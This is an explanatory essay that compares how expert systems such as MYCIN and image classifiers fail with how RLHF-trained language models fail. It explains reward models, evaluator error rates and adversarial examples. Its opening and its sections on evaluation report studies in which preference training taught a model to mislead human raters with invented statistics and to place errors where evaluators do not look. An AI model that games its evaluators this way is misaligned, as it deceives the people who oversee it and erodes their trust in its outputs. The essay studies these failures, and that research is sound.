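# How the failures of RLHF-trained models differ from those of earlier, brittle AI systems

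## The systems being compared and how each is built

AI systems built in different ways tend to fail in different ways. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described how a skin disease diagnosis program of their day might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles, an error anyone can reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recorded an error that was harder to catch. A language model chose the wrong one of two answers to a question about academic publishing and supported it with invented statistics. A paid reader, who had the source text and three minutes to decide, accepted the answer and pointed to the statistics as the reason.

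The model in the second case was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and most of the well-known chatbots since then have gone through some form of it. Older systems have a reputation for absurd mistakes outside their own domain, while language models trained on human approval have a reputation for errors that read well and sound confident. This raises the questions of whether the difference is one of kind, and whether errors that are hard to notice are a distinctive sign of training for an evaluator's approval. ("Evaluator" here means whoever or whatever judges an output, such as a paid rater, a user, an expert, another model or an automatic test.) Reputation is poor evidence on either question, because the car with measles is hypothetical,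 absurd mistakes make better stories than dull ones, and people can't tell stories about errors that nobody noticed.

### Expert systems

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules written by people, and the inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to each case. PUFF, a 1970s program for interpreting lung tests, had 55 rules, which its builders derived from a hundred cases with a specialist's help. One rule checks, among other things, whether the patient's airway obstruction is at least mild and whether the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas to the blood. If every condition holds, the program adds emphysema to its findings.

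The engine can work through the rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. In backward chaining, it starts from a possible conclusion, looks for rules that would establish it and checks their conditions, asking the user when it cannot work out an answer. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, used backward chaining. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three components: one to question the doctor and recommend treatment, one to explain the program's actions, and one through which experts updated the rules. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask for the rules behind it.

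The rules came from a slow exchange between specialists and programmers. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat described how programmers got a prototype running quickly, tried it on case after case, and asked the expert why whenever it gave a wrong answer, then added a rule. His example was a rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has X, and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when X is something patients lie about, such as insanity in the family, so somebody has to add an exception. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many narrow tasks, and that about as many again would bring a system most of the way to full expertise.

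Human judgement also shaped the earlier systems. A specialist looked at their outputs and objected to the wrong ones, and a person then turned each objection into a rule that other people could read. No automatic procedure searched for outputs that the specialist would accept.

### Perception models

A perception model learns from examples to do tasks such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, for which nobody has managed to write down good rules. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers choose a list of classes and collect pictures that people have labelled with them. For each picture, the network computes one score per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

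Training compares those numbers with the label. If the label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" 0.2, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. At 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.1. An algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this many times with more pictures.

The network scores only the classes on the list, so in its basic form it assigns one of them to any picture, including one that shows nothing on the list. The labeller labelled the picture by looking at it, before the network had produced any output, so the way the network presents its answer cannot change the label.

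### Base models

A language model starts out in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The network reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training on a very large amount of text produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it.

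*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of further training with two models' responses to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but the further training changed nearly everything else, and a reader would trust the second output far more readily.

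### RLHF, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this further training that later work treats as standard. The team started with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, hired 40 contractors and produced a model called InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them by the same next-token method as before. This is enough to make a model answer questions instead of adding more questions to the list. At this stage, nobody has judged any of the model's own replies.

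For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked alternative replies, mostly from the fine-tuned model, from better to worse. A person who could not write a good summary of a court case can still say which of two summaries seems better, and this is much of the appeal of ranking. It suits tasks where quality is hard to specify in advance.

Rankings from 40 people cannot keep up with a training run, so the third step is to build a substitute for the contractors. A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

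P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced those rankings.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads these replies during training. The reward model gives each reply a single score, whereas a base model gets a training signal for every token, so anything that improves the overall impression of a reply can raise its score.

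Left to itself this process would soon find the reward model's weak spots, because the reward model has only learned to imitate rankings of fairly ordinary text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each reply y to a prompt x, training tries to raise

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π_start(y given x) ],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, π_start is the probability under the model as it stood before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's replies, the logarithm is a standard measure of distance called the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, making a reply 150 times as likely as it was at the start costs about half a point of reward. A larger β keeps the model close to home, and a smaller one gives it more room to chase the score. Lambert explains the need for such restraint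 by noting that the reward signal is at best a proxy for what developers want.

Ouyang and his colleagues could repeat the comparison and reinforcement steps with fresh rankings, and commercial developers usually do so more than once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and his colleagues acknowledged that the preferences guiding the training were mostly those of their own labellers and researchers.

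### What developers combine now

Three variations on the recipe are now common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. AI feedback replaces the person who compares replies with a language model. This is cheap at scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it may carry over the judging model's biases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether software passes its tests.

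Developers mostly combine these methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made automatically checked rewards famous in 2025, finished training with a round that combined those rewards with preference reward models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model small enough to run on a user's own device, describes reinforcement learning that draws on reward models, automatic verifiers and signals of task success, and includes RLHF. For several large models of 2026, developers also train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do.

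A few models leave RLHF out. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning stage, so its developers saw no reason to train a reward model, which would have introduced noise. RLHF is usually only one of several parts of the training of a 2026 model described as "RLHF-trained", so an odd habit of that model may well come from another part.

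### Truth, human judgement and training score

"A good answer" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument about RLHF depends on distinguishing them. The output may be correct, a particular person with a given amount of time and given tools may judge it correct, or the training procedure may give it a high score. Wen and colleagues define all three separately. In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The training score depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, a rule the researchers chose to mimic how people check code.

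The two easy tests behind the training score predicted whether students would approve of a program better than the full set of tests used to measure correctness. The training score had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 between one student and another. The correlation between correctness and the students' verdicts was only 0.49.

An expert system like MYCIN has no training score. A classifier's score measures how well its output matches a label that someone attached to the input beforehand, and a base model's score measures how well it predicts text that someone had already written. In preference tuning, the score reflects an opinion of the model's own output. An automatically checked reward makes the score depend more on correctness, but only to the extent that the check is thorough, and two easy tests are not a thorough check.

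Approval and truthfulness often rise together. Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where the reply should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This counts in favour of RLHF, but labellers identified the inventions, so neither figure includes any they missed.

### "Pre-RLHF" as a method and as a period

"Pre-RLHF" describes a way of building systems at least as much as it does a date. Companies still run rule engines that descend from expert systems, and many image classifiers now in use have had no preference training. Mellum 2 is a language model from 2026. Conversely, researchers were training game-playing programs on human comparisons in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

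Comparing systems by date also mixes the effects of RLHF with those of other changes. A chatbot differs from MYCIN in its breadth, its fluency and the number of people who rely on it, and any of these might make its errors harder to notice, even if RLHF contributes little. Comparing the same model before and after preference training isolates the effect of that training, but the "before" model may already have had other fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues, for example, started with models that had already been trained to imitate question-answering arguments and correct programs, rather than with raw base models.

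## What it means for an error to be hard to notice

Whether an error is hard to notice depends on who is reading. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked four practising physicians to judge an early language model's answers to 150 medical questions. The physicians' ratings put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group, which included answers they found doubtful as well as ones they found wrong. Members of the public then read answers from that group and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as answers that doctors had written.

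How noticeable an error is depends on the evaluator's knowledge, time and tools. One natural measure is the probability that a given evaluator rejects the output. Another is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Both are hard to interpret without a description of the evaluator. For example, a reader who has only the quotation may miss a misquotation that the same reader would find in seconds with a searchable copy of the book.

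Noticing an error also takes effort. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In a later experiment, people rejected 42.3% of wrong answers when they were paid for correct answers and told at once whether they were right, compared with 20.0% otherwise. A 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers, perhaps because few people without the limit used the extra time to check.

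### Five properties that people run together

An error can be silent, fluent, confident, plausible or persuasive, and it can have any one of these properties while lacking another. People often use the words interchangeably to describe errors that readers miss.

| Property | Meaning | An error that has it | What this error lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The system gives no warning | A program diagnoses a rusty car with measles and shows no error message | Plausibility |
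| Fluent | The output is well formed | "I'm not sure, but I think the treaty dates from 1848", when it dates from 1846 | Confidence |
| Confident | The system states or scores the output as certain | A classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.99 for a photograph of a cushion | Fluency, since the output is only a label and a number |
| Plausible | The output fits what the reader expects | A satnav's arrival time is ten minutes out, and the screen warns that traffic data are missing | Silence |
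| Persuasive | The output moves the reader to accept it | A faulty argument talks a reader out of a correct belief | Plausibility, at least before the reader met the argument |

Silence, fluency and confidence are properties of the output, so people with different knowledge can usually agree on whether an answer has them. Plausibility depends on what the reader already expects, and persuasiveness depends on how the answer affects the reader. An error can also go undetected because nobody checked the output, regardless of how the error looks.

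People judge an error less harshly when it is plausible, even when they know about it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated the performance of a system that detects people in images. The average rating was 95.0 for perfect performance, 66.2 when the system missed someone in a plausible way, and 53.9 when the miss was implausible. Plausible misses still lowered the rating considerably, so participants had not simply overlooked them.

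The probability a language model gives an answer reflects the answer's fluency as well as its truth. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that, in most conditions, models gave their own wrong answers higher probabilities than correct answers in somebody else's wording. They also gave correct answers much higher probabilities than random wrong ones, so the probabilities carried some information about truth, but the wording could mask it.

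In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of a small study in which people scored chatbots' answers on several separately listed criteria. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the model and the reader produce the error jointly. That seems right about whether an error goes undetected, but a factual error, such as a wrong date, doesn't depend on the reader.

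### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

A reader may accept a wrong answer because it looks like a right one, or because the reader needs a lot of evidence before objecting to anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily the person reports one, given the same evidence.

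*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of errors that the reader catches and F the share of correct statements to which the reader wrongly objects. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better sensitivity, and a higher c means more reluctance to object. A reader who catches 80% of errors and objects to 20% of correct statements has a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of zero. Another reader catches only 50% of errors but objects to just 4.6% of correct statements. The second reader has the same d′, with a c of 0.84, and misses far more errors purely through reluctance to object.

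If readers miss more errors after a model's preference training, the errors may have come to look more like correct answers, or the readers may have become more accepting of everything the model writes. An experiment that reports only how many errors readers caught cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reporting the share of correct answers they rejected as well helps to distinguish them.

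Plausibility can lower sensitivity (d′) itself. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model evaluating answers had a d′ of 5.08 for wrong answers unrelated to the question, 2.57 for wrong answers chosen to be hard to reject, and 1.78 for its own wrong answers.

People without expertise are poor at telling a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw questions with answers and explanations from three language models and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see. In a second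 experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at separating right from wrong. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and the instructions forbade them to look anything up for the trivia questions, so an expert with a search engine might do much better.

General warnings that chatbots make mistakes are of limited use here, because a reader who knows that one answer in ten is wrong may still not know which one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for models, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

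### Two ways to count undetected errors

Suppose system A is wrong 30% of the time and readers catch 80% of its errors, while system B is wrong 10% of the time and readers catch 30% of its errors. Suppose also that readers always accept correct outputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that readers catch | 24 | 3 |
| Undetected errors per 100 outputs | 6 | 7 |
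| Outputs that readers accept | 76 | 97 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 70% |

A has fewer undetected errors per 100 outputs, but B has a smaller share of errors among the outputs its readers accept. The rankings differ because A's readers reject 24 outputs, so its six undetected errors are among 76 accepted outputs, while B's seven are among 97. Someone who asks each system 100 questions and acts on every accepted answer will make six mistakes with A and seven with B. Someone who instead keeps asking until they have 100 accepted answers will make about eight mistakes with A and seven with B.

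B's false positive rate is 70%, against 20% for A, and nearly all of the difference comes from removing obvious errors. B makes 21 fewer errors that readers would have caught and one more that they would have missed. A developer could raise the rate this way without making any error harder to notice, so a comparison of two models also needs the number of undetected errors per 100 outputs.

B's readers also have good reason to object less. According to the theory, an ideal reader objects only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If wrongly objecting is as bad as wrongly accepting, and being right is equally good either way, β is the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones, which is about 2.3 for A and 9 for B. An ideal reader should therefore want evidence almost four times as strong before objecting to B, even if both systems' errors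 look alike.

Real people shift in the same direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, which includes looking for weapons in luggage scans and for disease in medical images. When targets were rare, people became about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

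Two findings suggest that the effect would be smaller in people reading a chatbot's answers. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and chatbot users seldom get that feedback.

Research on automation supports this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking and thinking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition that covers both overlooking a problem because the system did not detect it and following the system's bad advice. A related idea, complacency, is monitoring a system less than one should. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though they still did worse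 than people performing the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

Adding evaluators or using AI ones does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups of people labelling data mostly missed fewer rare targets than individuals. But in one condition, where 10% of cases contained targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding judgements did not help. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-drafted financial briefs using a tool for looking up lines in company accounts. It checked less when researchers told it to expect fewer errors, looking up about one and a half fewer lines for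 each halving of the stated error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can cost more than verifying worse output.

In experiments on preference training, a more accurate model could have a higher false positive rate simply because readers check its answers less carefully. A fair test would show readers the same proportion of wrong answers from each model, without revealing which model wrote each answer.

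### What a distinctive signature would require

A medical sign is good evidence of a disease if it is common in people who have the disease and rare in people who do not. Fever is common in both malaria and influenza, so fever alone does little to help a doctor tell which of the two a patient has. Similarly, undetected errors would be distinctive of preference training only if they made up a large share of the errors of preference-tuned models and a small share of the errors of otherwise similar systems. If readers missed 20% of a model's errors before preference tuning and 70% after it, an error from the tuned model would be 3.5 times as likely to go undetected. If they missed 70% in both cases, an undetected error would be no evidence that the model had been preference-tuned.

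The requirement of rarity is the hardest to meet, because people miss many errors even when no training has adapted those errors to them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale, so fluent prose can't explain the result.

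Physicians in another study caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A high false positive rate is therefore too common to identify preference training on its own. Where a model's errors fall, and why, might still distinguish preference training from other causes. Three tests would help show a difference in kind.

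Errors should cluster where the evaluator does not look. For example, a model might write financial briefs that give the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, while the evaluator checks only the revenues. If errors were spread evenly, a third of them would be in the revenues. If only one in twenty were, the errors would be clearly clustered in the unchecked figures. But difficulty could produce the same pattern. An operating margin requires a division, while a revenue figure only has to be copied, so a model might get more margins wrong whatever the evaluator checked.

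If training against the evaluator produced the clustering, the same model should show less of it before that training, and similar training with a score that does not depend on the evaluator should not create it. Even if both hold, training could simply have removed the errors the evaluator noticed. The programmers who built expert systems did the same when they corrected the errors a specialist pointed out, so the remaining errors would tend to be ones the specialist had overlooked. The case for a difference in kind would be stronger if training also created new undetected errors, raising their number per 100 outputs.

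Finally, changing the evaluator during training should change where the model's errors cluster. If the new evaluator checks margins and ignores revenues, the errors should move from the margins to the revenues. Giving finished outputs to a different reader would not test this, because it changes which errors go undetected for any system. For example, language models that check clinical notes are especially prone to miss omissions, whereas the physicians in the planted-error study, who had a different task, caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

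## How expert systems and perception models fail outside their domain

Researchers at the time called expert systems "brittle". McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word because the systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and because "they usually don't recognize their own limitations". A system that can't recognise its limits can't warn anyone that it has passed them, so on this definition many failures of a brittle system should be silent, even though people remember expert systems for absurd failures that seem easy to see.

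McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Within its intended domain, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists working under the same constraints. McCarthy described two failures outside that domain, only one of which was immediately obvious.

### An unknown bacterium and a known one

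A MYCIN rule applies only if its conditions match the facts the program has stored about the case. The doctor types only single words or standard phrases, so a word missing from the program's vocabulary can't match any rule's conditions.

Researchers identified Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, only after the Stanford team had finished MYCIN. A doctor who typed in the name of such a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". The name matched nothing in the program, so no rule applied and MYCIN recommended no treatment. This is a fairly harmless way to fail, because the doctor learns immediately that the program can't help.

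MYCIN's vocabulary included the bacterium that causes cholera. When a user reported it in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy thought the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the patient most urgently needs water and salts.

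McCarthy did not list the rules involved, but the outline is clear enough. The organism's name matched the conditions of rules that lead from organisms to drugs, and those rules worked. The program had no rule about keeping the patient alive in the meantime, and it could not detect that one was missing. MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death, so nobody could have written a rule to warn that the patient would die before the drug worked. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, add that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment helps to cure them.

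The program stops when it lacks a word but not when it lacks a relevant consideration, so adding knowledge can make a failure harder to notice. If the program lacks an organism's name, it gives no advice about that organism. Once somebody adds the name and a matching drug, it gives advice even if the case depends on something else that the program doesn't consider.

Whether anyone notices the cholera error depends on the user. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment, and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the questions after the lecture, McCarthy said that with MYCIN "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense". Experts disagreed about whether that was good enough. When McCarthy asked some of them whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes for their microcomputers, some said yes, provided that somebody kept its knowledge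 up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this harsher view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that their users are idiots. Nobody had put MYCIN into routine use, so there is no record of how many such errors doctors would have missed.

### The car with measles

Doug Lenat told the best-known story about brittleness for some thirty years, and it changed along the way. The 1987 version was a one-line hypothetical about a ten-year-old car. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), which Lenat co-wrote, presents a dialogue in which the "patient" is a 1969 Chevrolet with rust spots. A skin disease program asks whether there are spots on the body (yes), what colour they are (reddish-brown) and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere (no), and diagnoses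 measles. *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, a set of Lenat's slides from about 2019, gives the diagnosis a confidence of 92.71% but leaves out the car.

Other versions of the story make stronger claims. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat said that MYCIN, given a description of a rusted-out car, would report what kind of meningitis the car most likely had. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) says Lenat's own Chevy received the measles diagnosis in the 1980s. The story was certainly about a rusty car, but none of these texts shows that anyone typed the answers into a working program, and the 92.71% should not be treated as a measurement.

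It is a fair parody all the same. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, complained that builders of expert systems used the fourth and fifth decimal places of their "certainty factors" to make one rule slightly outrank another. A certainty factor is a number that expresses how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors for the same conclusion, a and b, as

a + b(1 − a).

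Suppose one rule supports measles at 0.73 because the spots are reddish, and another supports it at 0.73 because they are spread evenly over the body. The total is 0.73 + 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.9271, which happens to match Lenat's figure exactly. The formula combines only the two rules' values and has no term for whether the patient has skin.

The imagined program reports high confidence and gives no warning. The error is easy to see only because readers know that the patient is a Chevrolet. A clerk who saw "The patient has measles" in a list of the day's diagnoses would have no reason to question it.

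Panton and colleagues describe a more ordinary business example, in which an expert system approves a car loan for an applicant who reports being 18 years old and having spent twenty years in the same job. Anyone reading both entries would see the contradiction, but companies buy such systems so that employees don't have to read them. They also warn that a typist who swaps a patient's weight and age could cause a dangerous prescription. The system's output would be a dose, and that number might not look odd.

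### Lenat's diagnosis and the attempted cure

Lenat thought all these mistakes came from a lack of general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People's plateau is much broader and slopes more gently at the edge, because they have layers of more general knowledge beneath their specialist knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then experience with the same company's other products, then turning the device off and on, and finally hitting it. A skin disease program has no general knowledge to fall back on and lacks even the fact that only living things get diseases.

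In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to supply the knowledge that expert systems lacked by spending a decade building a large knowledge base of everyday facts and rules of thumb. They expected this to make adding new knowledge easier too, since an editor could copy a similar entry and change the details.

In his talk on common sense knowledge, from the same period, Lenat explains how general knowledge could help a program find the limits of its own rules. His example was the rule that a patient who reports a symptom has it. Lenat had the program place "asking a question" in a hierarchy of more general concepts, including communication. Communication requires, for instance, that one party want to inform the other and that the other understand. Negating each requirement gives a way for the rule to fail. The patient may be lying, or the doctor may have misunderstood. The example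 yielded about half a dozen possibilities, including plausible ones that Lenat's team had not thought of. Concepts further up the hierarchy gave stranger ones, such as that there were never two people in the room.

A program that can list the conditions its rule depends on is less likely to fail silently, because it can check them or at least show them to the user. By 1995, a prototype was applying general knowledge to databases and flagging violations of common sense, such as employees who joined the company before they were born, and a similar check would have stopped the car loan.

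In the talk, Lenat estimated that the cure would need half a million facts and about 250 person-years of work. By 1994, the estimate had grown from one million rules to two million and then four million, and Lenat told WIRED that 20 to 40 million more items had to be added over the next decade. The slides from about 2019 give a total of 24.5 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

Lenat's slides contain some evidence that breadth helped. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, built an application to select patients for clinical trials at the Cleveland Clinic, and had to add about 120,000 pieces of knowledge for it. In a typical case, about 95% of the rules and facts Cyc used had already been in the system for years. That is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show how often the remaining gaps led to wrong answers.

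Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, found some of those gaps in a short session with Cyc in 1994. Cyc had the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that people die without food, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). This is the same cholera problem that Cyc was built to avoid. Cyc by then held far more knowledge than MYCIN ever did, and a user who asked it about soup would have seen nothing wrong. Lenat still predicted in 2002 that Cyc would underlie almost all the applications that people run on computers, which has not happened.

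### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

MYCIN could at least fail to find a match, whereas a basic image classifier always picks one of its classes. It can also be highly confident in that choice, because of softmax, the formula that turns its scores into probabilities. For a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the formula is

p(class i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3)).

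Suppose this network is given a photograph of a cushion and produces scores of 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The network therefore gives "cat" a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 99.1%. Because the three probabilities must add up to one, the output cannot indicate that the image is none of the three.

A class can get a high probability even if its score is low. If we subtract 10 from each score, giving −4, −9 and −10, every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out, so "cat" still gets 99.1%. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A picture that looks very little like a cat, and even less like a dog or a rabbit, can therefore get the same probability of "cat" as an excellent photograph of one.

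Stretching the scores, by contrast, has a large effect. Doubling them to 12, 2 and 0 gives "cat" a probability of 99.995%. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that this matters for ReLU networks, a very common type. Under mild conditions, scaling up an input in almost any direction pushes the probability of some class towards 100%. Such a network therefore becomes most confident on inputs far from anything in its training data, where it should be least sure.

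A fourth class called "none of these" would help if the network gave it a high score. If the cushion scored 9 in that class, the class would get 95.2% of the probability and "cat" would get 4.7%. But to learn to give such scores, the network needs training examples of things that are not cats, dogs or rabbits, and there are a great many of those.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that neural networks would misclassify with high confidence. They started with random images, kept those to which a network gave the highest probability for some class, altered them slightly at random, and repeated this for thousands of generations. With a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of about 88% across those classes, though people could rarely identify them as anything.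 Images that looked like television static generally scored much lower, but still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes.

The researchers then added a 1,001st class for fooling images and retrained the network. When they tried to fool it again, its median confidence in the new images was only about 12%. The same remedy did not work for a smaller network that read handwritten digits. After each of many rounds of retraining, they could still find new meaningless images that the network accepted as digits with over 99% confidence.

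Adversarial examples start with a picture that the network classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) used a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to see, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

They argued that many tiny changes add up when each one pushes the score the same way. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If an attacker changes each pixel value by ε, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, the score rises by εmn. A small colour picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so with ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01, the score rises by 10.5. Adding that much to the "rabbit" score in the cushion example would turn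 99.1% cat into 98.9% rabbit. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

Any of these mistakes is obvious to a person who sees the picture. A program that receives only the classifier's output, such as a filter that sorts uploaded photographs, gets the label "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence and can't tell that it is wrong.

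### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

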